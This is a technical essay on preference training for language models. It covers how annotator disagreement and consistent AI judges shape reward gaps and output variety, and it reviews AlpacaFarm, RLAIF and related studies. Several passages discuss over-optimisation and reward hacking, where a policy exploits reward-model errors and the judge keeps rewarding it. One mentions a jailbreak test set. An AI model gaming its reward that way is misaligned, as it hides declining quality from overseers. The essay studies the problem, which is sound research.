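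The ten annotators always pick their favourite, so each one's entropy is zero and all 1.85 bits come from differences between them. The noisy judge is a single chooser, so all 1.55 bits are randomness. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between, since the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment often contradicted themselves. If each of the ten annotators picked at random half the time, the collection's entropy would rise to 1.96 bits, but only 0.41 of those would come from differences in taste.

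### Where the selection argument fails

The identity compares a group with its average member, so a particular judge can still be more varied than the group. Suppose a judge never contradicts itself and always chooses style A for storms, B for harbours, C for shipwrecks and D for beaches. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, 25% of its selections are in each style, which gives 2 bits of entropy compared with the annotators' 1.85. But its collection is narrow within each subject, because every storm poem is in style A. A model that learns from it may write in four styles overall but give a user who keeps asking for storm poems the same style every time.

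Ten annotators add no variety if they all like A best. $Z$ then carries no information about the choice, and they select the same poems as the single judge. The human advantage in the table comes entirely from the assumption that the annotators' tastes differ.

The example also guarantees one candidate in every style, whereas real candidates usually come from the model itself. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to have any of the four styles, and the judge ranks them A, B, C, D. With two candidates per prompt, the judge selects 44% A, 31% B, 19% C and 6% D, because A is often not among the options. The selected data still has 3.4 effective styles, even though the judge is perfectly consistent. A's share rises to 68% with four candidates and 99% with 16. At AlpacaFarm's default of 1,024, the judge would select only A. The number of candidates can therefore matter as much as the judge's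 consistency.

Developers may also repeat the process by fine-tuning on the selected poems, sampling new candidates from the resulting model and selecting again. In a simple example, two styles, A and B, are equally common at first, each prompt gets two candidates, and the model reproduces the mix it was trained on. A judge that always prefers A raises A's share to 75% after one round, 94% after two and 99.6% after three. If a different annotator judges each prompt, and 60% of annotators prefer A, the share rises to 55%, 60% and 65% over the same rounds, and reaches 89% after ten.

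In this set-up, disagreement slows the loss of the minority style but doesn't stop it, because B becomes rarer among the candidates and the annotators who like it get fewer chances to choose it. If the developer guaranteed a candidate in each style, as in the four-style example, each style's share of the selected poems would match the share of annotators who prefer it in every round. A rule that kept the best poem in each style would prevent the narrowing even with a single judge.

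### From split votes to reward gaps

Methods that use a reward model don't copy the selected answers directly. What counts is the size of the gap between the scores of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of the votes goes to poem A and the rest to poem B, the gap that fits the votes best is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.41, a 75/25 split gives 1.10, and a 99/1 split gives 4.60. Putting this gap into the exact solution for the policy gives

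$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the voters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference model writes both poems equally often, the trained policy writes A this often:

| Votes for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
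| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | All but about one draw in 10²⁰ |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the vote. At β = 0.1 it raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 60/40 split becomes roughly 98/2. B would keep a tenth of the draws only if the vote were closer than about 55/45. Disagreement therefore protects variety only if the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the minority's answer is still very rare, though less rare than it would be without disagreement.

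The gap depends only on $p$, not on why the labels are split. If a judge always prefers A and the developer flips a quarter of its labels, the reward model receives the same 75/25 split as it would if three quarters of human annotators preferred A and the rest preferred B.

A single judge can also produce soft labels, such as the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 that Bai and colleagues used. A reward model that fitted those labels exactly would never score two answers more than 0.41 apart, the same gap that a 60/40 split among people would produce. So a consistent judge need not produce large gaps if the developer keeps its labels soft. But limiting labels to this range can also give a slightly better answer and an obviously better one the same label of 0.6.

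All of this assumes that the reward model correctly predicts how people's preferences actually split. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Their average estimate had a correlation with the model's prediction of 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts where several answers could be right. For the latter, the model's predicted share was off by an average of 26 percentage points.

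An error of that size can make the policy's output much less varied. If a reward model mistakes a 60/40 split for 86/14, the policy at β = 0.5 writes the favoured poem 97% of the time, compared with 69% under an accurate reward model. Some of the error may be the annotators', though, because they were guessing how other people would vote. Padmakumar and colleagues also trained a version that required a wider gap between the two scores in a pair when ten sampled verdicts from a language model agreed. That raised the correlation on prompts with several right answers from 0.57 to 0.63.

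### What happens when every label agrees

When $p$ reaches 1, the gap $\ln(p/(1-p))$ becomes infinite, and no finite penalty can balance it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if everyone prefers A, the best policy never writes B, whatever the value of β. The penalty also has less and less influence as the votes approach unanimity.

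Human labels can have this problem too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true 80/20 preference that looks unanimous because the dataset contains only a few votes. Three people drawn from that population will all agree 52% of the time. A single label can't show any disagreement, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that developers commonly record just one comparison per prompt. A model that fits such data perfectly will treat each person's choice as the whole population's.

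Human labels and a consistent judge's labels still differ across pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer rhymed poems, and each pair of one rhymed and one unrhymed poem gets one label. Rhymed poems then win 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that learns the general value of rhyme, without memorising each pair, will learn a moderate gap between the rewards for rhymed and unrhymed poems. If a judge always prefers rhyme, rhymed poems win every comparison, and the labels don't limit the gap even when the model learns the general pattern. Disagreement among people therefore limits the gap only to the extent that the model generalises.

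Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues offer a related reason why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected than the theory implies. Developers usually regularise the reward model, which discourages it from fitting the labels too closely, so the gaps between its scores are smaller than the data imply. These smaller gaps keep the KL penalty effective. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can still limit the problem.

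Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), keeps the gaps finite. The reward for an answer is simply its average chance of beating the alternatives, which can't exceed 1. With two equally common poems, the policy's odds in favour of A are then

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta}\right).$$

At β = 0.1, the policy writes A 99.3% of the time if the labels are unanimous and 73% of the time if they split 60/40. Under Bradley–Terry, the same 60/40 split leads it to write A 98% of the time. At β = 1, even unanimous labels lead it to write A only 62% of the time, so the developer can again use β to control how far the policy moves.

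Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on toy problems without a language model. One problem had three options, and each pair appeared once in the data with a consistent winner. DPO put all its probability on the top option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. In another problem, one option never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero.

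IPO also has weaknesses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the IPO loss controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities and doesn't keep either one close to its original value. When the labelled pairs cover few of the possible answers, as they almost always do for text, many policies achieve the same loss, and some may be far from the reference model. The solution also depends on how the developer sampled the answers in the labelled pairs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating the sampling strategy and the reference policy as separate inputs.

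### One score for several tastes

With more than two poems, a reward model must combine tastes that may rank the poems quite differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the annotator's identity "hidden context", because it affects the label but the reward model never receives it. The paper proves that an ordinary reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking.

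Suppose the ten annotators with favourites in the proportions 4/3/2/1 have these full rankings:

| Annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Four | A, C, B, D |
| Three | B, C, D, A |
| Two | C, B, D, A |
| One | D, C, B, A |

Style C wins an average of 73% of its comparisons with the other styles, B wins 60%, A wins 40% and D wins 27%. The reward model therefore scores C highest, even though only two of the ten annotators like it best. A has the most first choices but comes third, because six people put it last. If the reference model writes all four styles equally often, the policy at β = 1 writes C 46% of the time, B 29%, A 15% and D 9%. At β = 0.1 it writes C 99% of the time, so training on the preferences of ten people who disagree has produced almost uniform output in a compromise style.

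The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real datasets satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. For example, if some pairs are compared more often than others, the average behind each score changes.

Averaging can be what a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds random error with the same distribution to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people, under mild conditions. This assumption fits label noise well, because an annotator's slips are equally likely to help either poem, but it doesn't fit taste, which raises the value of some answers for some people and lowers it for others.

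Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate harmful averaging with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but their labels don't show how much it matters to them, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it lower scores. The paper proves that no method can always recover an answer's average value to users from comparisons alone, however many there are. The same limit applies to a model judge, because its labels also leave out how much each answer matters to different users.

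They then looked for averaging in a real dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. Training only on the harmlessness labels reduced this to 3.7%, and training on both gave 25.1%. The combined model's figure falls between the other two, but almost any form of averaging would have had that result, so it doesn't show that the model followed the Borda rule in particular. A simulation with a known answer gives better support for the Borda rule, because the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

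### How training can amplify a majority

Even with a perfect reward model, a policy might not keep the annotators' proportions. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) first consider training without a penalty, where a 51/49 split is enough for the policy to give the majority's answer every time. They call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

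With a KL penalty, they find that the policy reproduces the reward model's split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. The second condition never holds for a language model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the reference model writes B nine times as often. At β = 1 the trained policy still writes B 86% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it writes A 86% of the time. The annotators' split is the same in both cases, so a policy's proportions can be poor evidence of how people voted.

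Xiao and colleagues consider the reference model the main cause of collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from two fairly small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers in a pair. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of the difference in probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

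This is weaker evidence about variety than it may appear. Two versions of a poem can differ enormously in probability because one has an extra stanza, and readers would lose little if the longer version were dropped. Variety in styles or viewpoints depends on the combined probability of all the texts in each one. The experiment didn't measure that, so the reference model's preference between styles might be weaker than its preference between two particular texts.

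Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about a small β. The policy depends on the reward model's gap divided by β, so β can correct gaps that are the wrong size. Suppose the true split is 75/25, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10, but a heavily regularised reward model learns a gap of only 0.11. At β = 0.1 the policy still reproduces the 75/25 split, whereas with the correct gap the same β would erase almost all of the disagreement. The table of splits and penalties therefore applies as it stands only to a reward model that fits the votes.

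According to Xiao and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue that one reward function can't represent diverse preferences, which attributes more of the narrowing to the reward model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that training on a single reward can amplify majority preferences to near-total dominance. The two explanations are compatible, because combining different tastes into one score can misrepresent people before the policy is trained, and a weak penalty during training can exaggerate the preferences in even an accurate score.

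Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse or helps cause it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that collapse can't happen if the reference model gives every option some probability, because the best policy will then do so too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that optimising the penalised objective correctly naturally reduces diversity. Both claims follow from the same equation. In the 75/25 example at β = 0.1, the minority's poem keeps a probability above zero, but a user would have to ask about 59,000 times to expect to see it once. That amounts to a collapse in output variety, even though the proof's condition is met.

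GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common settings that lead to concentrated outputs, a weak penalty and equal rewards. When rewards are equal, the score gap is zero, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds at every value of β. If two styles score the same but the reference model writes one of them 95% of the time, the trained policy will write it 19 times as often as the other. Training hasn't reduced the variety between the two styles, but a judge with no preference between them would not make the rarer one more common.

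*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward. In this view, the penalty counteracts the pressure without removing its cause, and needs careful tuning.

Part of the difficulty is that the penalty does two jobs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the decomposition

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

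The first term rewards variety and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Since β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the policy improve also weakens the reward for variety. Karouzos and colleagues' list of proposed remedies includes decoupled regularisation (Slocum and colleagues, 2025), which gives the two terms separate weights.

Xiao and colleagues kept only the entropy term, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's split exactly. OPT-1.3B then produced nonsense, because the entropy term also rewards variety among meaningless strings. Its perplexity was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. A revised version avoided this by keeping the reference model's influence over very unlikely text. It reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B,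 but this mismatch doesn't directly measure how varied the policy's answers are.

### Which training methods keep the split

The same labels can have very different effects depending on the method. The table below shows how often the trained model writes poem A in two illustrative cases. In the first, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and in the second, a model judge always prefers A. Both poems start out equally common, and the trained model fits its training data exactly except where noted.

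| Training method | Annotators split 60/40 | Judge always prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on individual annotators' choices | 60% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the majority's choice | 100% | 100% |
| Best-of-16 selection with a reward model | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO, β = 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% | 100% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 73% | 99.3% |

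The size of the gap doesn't affect best-of-n selection, so a 51/49 split has the same effect as a 99/1 split. B is selected only when all 16 candidates are in its style. For reinforcement learning and DPO, the 100% figures assume that nothing limits the reward gap. A regularised reward model or soft labels would lower them, possibly by a lot if the penalty is strong.

The 60% figures depend on the model learning proportions that hold across prompts. With one label per prompt, a model that memorised its data would write A for 60% of the training prompts and B for the other 40%. The training set would look just as varied, but a user who repeated one of those prompts would get the same style each time.

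Fine-tuning on individual choices, a strong KL penalty and IPO can all preserve annotators' disagreement in the finished model. Majority voting and best-of-n selection discard it, and so does a weak KL penalty unless the reward gaps are very small. A developer who already uses one of the methods that discard it would lose little more variety by switching from people to a model judge. The switch may still change which style remains, because a judge that always prefers A would choose A where the ten annotators' reward model chose C.

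## What did AlpacaFarm show about simulated annotators that disagree?

AlpacaFarm is the best-known experiment to compare one consistent model judge with a group of simulated annotators who disagree. People preferred the model trained on the consistent judge's labels. The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that adds or removes one ingredient at a time, and found that the other model's disadvantage came mostly from random label flips rather than from disagreement between annotators.

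Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in 2023 to compare training methods. It succeeds if it ranks the methods as human labels would, even if the models it produces are mediocre, so it has to reproduce the inconsistency of human labels as well as the preferences in them. Its rankings of 11 systems closely matched the human rankings, with a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for only the systems the researchers had trained themselves.

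### Thirteen annotators and a coin

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers. They then had the model write two answers to each of 10,000 more instructions, and had both people and simulated annotators label the pairs.

One set of simulated labels came from a pool of 13 annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in the number of worked examples, the output format and how many pairs the model judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also stated a preference, one for long answers and one for short ones. No annotator was told to favour, say, plain language or rhyme. All 13 ran at temperature 1, so an annotator could choose differently if it judged the same pair again.

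Instead of picking the better of two responses, ChatGPT often gave replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". The simulator had to produce a winner for every pair, so the researchers made words like "Neither" and "Both" less probable. This was reasonable, but it also removed ChatGPT's only way of marking a pair as a matter of taste.

For training, Dubois and colleagues then added the 25% label flips. They replaced half of the pool's labels with fair coin tosses. Half of those tosses went against the annotator's choice, so a quarter of all labels were reversed. This also halved the cost, because the random labels didn't require a paid model call. They left the flips out when they used the pool to evaluate finished models.

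The consistent judge was a single GPT-4 prompt from the same pool, run at temperature 0 on five pairs at a time.

### What the variance figures measure

Without flips, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. One of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68% on its own. When a coin decides half the labels, the pool's agreement should fall to about 57%, but Dubois and colleagues argue that the flips don't make the pool less faithful, because they favour neither answer.

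AlpacaFarm measures inconsistency as "variance", the share of cases in which one label differs from the majority of three other labels for the same pair. A judge that never changes its choice scores 0, and coin tosses score 0.5. Human annotators scored 0.35, the pool of simulated annotators 0.26, the same pool with some labels flipped 0.43, and the single GPT-4 prompt 0.1.

Like a rate of agreement, this variance can't separate differences in taste from random noise. A judge that never changes its choice would score 0.33 if 25% of its choices were flipped at random, almost the same as the human 0.35. Matching the human figure also doesn't seem to have required the pool, since adding the same flips to the single prompt would raise its variance from 0.1 to roughly 0.37, closer to the human figure than the noisy pool's 0.43.

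A table of judges from AlpacaEval, the researchers' later tool for automatic evaluation, shows the problem more clearly. ChatGPT was as inconsistent as people, with the same variance of 0.34, but it agreed with the human majority only 57% of the time, compared with 66% for a person. A rule that always picks the longer answer had a variance of zero and agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Llama 3 70B had the lowest variance of the language models listed, at 0.08, and one of the strongest preferences for longer answers. When two answers differed clearly in length, it chose the longer one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for people.

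Even at temperature 0, a judge's choices can change with the order of the answers or of the pairs in a batch. The same table lists a variance of 0.19 for what appears to be the same GPT-4 judge that had a variance of 0.1 in the original paper. The single-prompt judge may therefore have been less consistent than the usual figure of 0.1 suggests, though it was still far more consistent than the human annotators.

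Annotators in the pool differed mostly because they used different models. When Dubois and colleagues compared every annotator with every other, the annotators formed three clusters, one for each model (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003), so rewording a prompt added less disagreement than switching models. Some of the gap between clusters may reflect different priorities, like those Cao and colleagues later found among 21 judges. But ChatGPT's poor agreement with people suggests that some of the gap was a difference in skill.

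On average, the simulated annotators had similar preferences to people. They chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, and an answer with a list 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people. These averages don't show whether individual simulated annotators differed from one another in the ways that individual people do.

### Screening the people

The human labels were also more uniform than labels from an open crowd would have been. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 pairs and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own choices. Each of the 16 agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the pairs. Most of the five student authors had agreed with one another on each test pair. During the main work, the team compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's and dropped one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, along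 with that person's labels. The paper's discussion of limitations gives the final number of crowdworkers as 13.

Someone who clicks at random would also agree with GPT-4 half the time, so dropping that person may have been sensible. A careful annotator with unusual taste could get the same score, though. The instructions invited annotators to follow their own taste ("you might prefer one poem over another poem"), but these annotators had already shown that they mostly agreed with the researchers.

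The human variance of 0.35 therefore describes only annotators who passed screening. An unscreened group would probably have disagreed more, though we can't tell how much of the extra disagreement would have come from differences in taste. Using GPT-4 to check the annotators also makes their labels a slightly less independent standard for judging GPT-4.

### Random flips produced the over-optimisation

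Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the answers. Dubois and colleagues looked for it by running PPO for more steps and by increasing n in best-of-n selection and expert iteration. They plotted each model's win rate, the share of its answers preferred to Davinci003's, against its average reward.

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n selection did best at about n = 16. Win rates followed a similar pattern with labels from the noisy pool. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people had rated PPO higher. A researcher relying on that judge would have picked the wrong method and trained for too long.

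The main text attributes the difference to annotator variability, which covers both disagreement within the pool and the flips. The ablation in the appendix separates them. It crosses the two kinds of judge with the presence or absence of flips, trains a reward model on each set of labels and then selects the best of ever more answers. Together with the main experiments, it gives this picture:

| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimisation | Human-rated win rate after PPO |
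|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | No | 50% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt with flips | Not reported | Apparently, but weaker | Not tested |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | No | Not tested |
| Pool of 13 with flips | 0.43 | Yes, the strongest in the ablation | 43% |

Even without flips, the simulated annotators in the pool disagreed considerably, yet the pool's win rate kept rising with n, as the single prompt's did. Adding flips to the single prompt seemed to produce over-optimisation without a pool. With flips, the pool made over-optimisation stronger, so its disagreement contributed, but the flips caused most of the effect.

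Dubois and colleagues also tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels. They chose 25% because it was the smallest of these rates that produced over-optimisation. So the simulated curve resembles the human one partly because they tuned the rate, and the resemblance does not show that a quarter of human labels are random errors.

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of answers, and with unlimited data, randomly flipped labels would not change that ranking. The damage must therefore come from limited data. With 10,000 pairs, some flipped labels will happen to favour answers that share an irrelevant feature, and the reward model learns to score that feature highly. The top scorer among 1,000 answers then tends to be one whose score is too high. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions,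 where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most.

Disagreement within the pool didn't have the same effect, perhaps only because there was less of it in total, with a variance of 0.26. It was probably also concentrated on close calls, where a wrong label does less harm, whereas random flips are equally likely on every pair. In one example from the annotators' instructions, the task is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?", and one of the two answers simply names Paris. Hardly any annotator would prefer that answer, but with random flips it would win in a quarter of such pairs.

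Human disagreement may also have effects that random flips don't reproduce, even when the amount of inconsistency is similar. If the test of different flip rates used the pool, as seems likely, flipping 17.5% of its labels would have given a variance of about 0.37 to 0.39, slightly above the 0.35 for people. Yet those labels produced no over-optimisation, while the human labels did. The comparison is rough, because people judged the models in one case and simulated annotators did in the other.

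### How people rated the trained models

The consistent judge did better than the noisy pool when people rated models after PPO. The model trained on human labels had a win rate of 55%, compared with 50% for the single GPT-4 prompt's labels and 43% for the noisy pool's. The win rate before preference training was 44%. Training on the noisy pool's labels therefore didn't improve people's ratings, while training on the single prompt's labels closed about half the gap to human labels.

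The standard error of these win rates was about 1.7 percentage points, so the single prompt's seven-point lead over the noisy pool is unlikely to be due to chance in the ratings. The five-point deficit relative to human labels is less certain. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the seven points is due to disagreement, because the noisy pool has both the weaker judges and the flips, while the single prompt has neither. People never rated a PPO model trained on the pool without flips, or one trained on the single prompt with them. The ablation suggests that the flips are the more likely cause, but it used best-of-n selection and simulated ratings.

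The human labels are also evidence against choosing a judge just for its consistency, since a judge can consistently favor the wrong things. At 0.35, the human labels were far less consistent than the single prompt's, yet they produced the best model. One reason could be that the people who rated the models came from the same small, screened group as those who wrote the labels, so training on those labels taught the model what its raters liked.

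Simulated ratings have the same weakness in a stronger form. The pool rated PPO trained on its own noisy labels at 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for the starting model, but people saw no improvement. The finding that the single prompt caused no over-optimisation also rests on GPT-4's ratings of models trained on GPT-4's labels. If the policy had learned to exploit a quirk of the judge, such as a preference for certain phrases, the same judge would have kept rewarding it. The paper gives human ratings for only one checkpoint of that model, after 30 steps of PPO, so people might have noticed a decline later in training.

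### Later tests of label flips

Later experiments support the finding that random flips make training worse, but over-optimisation can happen without them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used AlpacaFarm's data and labelled it with AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of human annotators. The labels were perfectly consistent until they added flips. Without flips, over-optimisation in best-of-n selection was hard to see on average, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which they note fits AlpacaFarm's ablation. But some of their individual reward models did over-optimise on clean labels. Earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which they built on, used only clean labels and found over-optimisation with reward models and datasets of every size tested.

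Khalaf and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n selection can over-optimise without label noise, and that the effect is more pronounced with 25% noise and more apparent with less training data. This suggests that optimising a policy hard enough against any imperfect reward model will eventually make its outputs worse, and that random errors make this happen sooner. Training on labels from AlpacaFarm's single prompt may not have reached that point, or the ratings may have hidden the decline.

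Tests with newer models had similar results. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On Skywork, a carefully curated preference dataset, accuracy fell from 84% with the original labels to 69% when they flipped 20% of them and 61% when they flipped 40%. In a separate test of PPO, flipping 30% of the labels cut the trained model's win rate from 74.3% to 48.7%, with a decline late in training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise lowered the true reward for every algorithm in its comparison. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO was among the methods whose accuracy dropped fastest as the share of flipped labels rose.

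We can learn little about differences in taste from these experiments, because they flip labels instead of recruiting annotators who want different things. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still swaps the winner and loser in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs to model human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", although real disagreement isn't spread evenly across a dataset.

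Some recent work no longer assumes that noise is spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in a well-known dataset from Anthropic are noisy. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and so prefer a different reply from the one the paper treats as truly preferred. This is a more realistic account of where disagreement comes from, but the method still counts taste as noise and tries to remove it.

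Zhang, Jing and colleagues show why removing disagreement can seem to improve a model. They sorted a dataset by how easily a reward model learned each pair of answers, then trained new reward models on different parts of it. For helpfulness, a policy trained with the reward model from the easily learned half beat the comparison answers 40.7% of the time and lost 21.6%, compared with 32.0% and 25.0% for the full dataset. The part with the most erratic training produced the worst policy, and on inspection it included many pairs that people find hard to tell apart. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the gain is in quality as rated by one consistent judge, and the study did not check whether readers with minority preferences were worse off.

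### Two readings for output variety

Dubois and colleagues reported win rates and average lengths but didn't measure output variety. Variety came up only when they tuned their methods. They raised the temperature for best-of-n selection because more varied candidates helped it. In another method, Quark, they dropped a term that rewards varied output because even a small amount of it badly damaged the text's fluency.

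A consistent judge may give a cleaner signal and so produce a better model. This fits the seven-point lead in win rate over the noisy pool, but it could be true whether a consistent judge increases variety, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

The other reading is an inference from the over-optimisation curves. If quality appears to keep rising, a developer has no reason to stop, and the longer optimisation may narrow the model's outputs further. With human labels, best-of-n selection did best near n = 16. With the single prompt, it was still improving at much larger values. Suppose that the kind of poem a judge scores highest makes up 1% of the candidates. Best-of-16 would return it 15% of the time, and best-of-1024 almost always. In this example, the cleaner labels narrow the output only indirectly, by hiding the drop in quality that would have made the developer stop at 16.

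AlpacaFarm's own human-rated comparison doesn't test this, because the model trained on the single prompt's labels had 30 steps of PPO and the one trained on the noisy pool's labels had 40. The researchers also settled on different KL coefficients, 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, partly because the reward models' scores were on different scales. Even if someone measured how varied the finished models' outputs were, it would be hard to separate the effect of the labels from that of the settings.

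Noisy labels don't reliably keep a policy close to the reference model. In the PPO test by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, the policy trained with flipped labels ended up further from the reference model in KL divergence than the one trained with clean labels. A policy can move far from the reference model by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. This doesn't necessarily make its answers less varied, since it could move to a different but equally varied set, but some over-optimised models clearly do become repetitive. When Coste and colleagues asked one of theirs for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then kept repeating, with small changes, that the airport was a major hub.

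## Do AI labels give narrower data or models than human labels?

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of answers, then compared how varied their outputs were. Lee and colleagues trained such models but measured only quality. The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from a related practice, filtering instruction data by a model judge's scores. In a 2023 experiment, data filtered this way covered fewer kinds of task than a random sample, but the experiment didn't test whether human judges would have narrowed the data less.

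### The same pairs, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues studied Reddit post summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took a public dataset of answer pairs with human labels and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. The human-label and AI-label versions therefore had the same prompts, candidate answers and training method. For the two dialogue tasks, the reward models also started from the same checkpoint.

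People then ranked answers from the trained models and the starting model. Both kinds of training made answers longer, so the figures in brackets are estimates of what the result would have been with answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
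| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

For harmless dialogue, people judged each answer separately and rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model.

All of these figures measure quality, as do the 55%, 50% and 43% win rates in AlpacaFarm. An evaluator saw one answer per model for each prompt, so a model would not have scored lower for giving the same answer every time it was given a particular prompt. The harmless rate is even less informative about variety, because a model that gave the same refusal to every dubious request would score 100%. Lee and colleagues don't report how often their models refused. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a measure of output variety.

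The two models may have written differently despite their equal win rates with human raters, because their reward models learned somewhat different preferences. On held-out human labels for helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred answer 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels did so 67.8% of the time. For summaries, the figures were 79.3% and 74.2%.

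In theory, the difference in variety should be small, because the KL penalty was weak in both arms. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the penalty a weight of 0.05, which corresponds to a β of about 0.053 in the standard objective. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split, the ideal policy at that β would give the majority's answer 99.95% of the time, so human disagreement would have preserved very little variety. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy, so both models probably kept more variety than this. Still, a set-up with such a weak penalty is a poor test of whether human labels preserve variety.

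A model judge also influenced the human-label arm. In both arms, Lee and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each policy to keep by having a language model compare answers from four high-scoring checkpoints with the starting model's, and by reading a dozen examples themselves.

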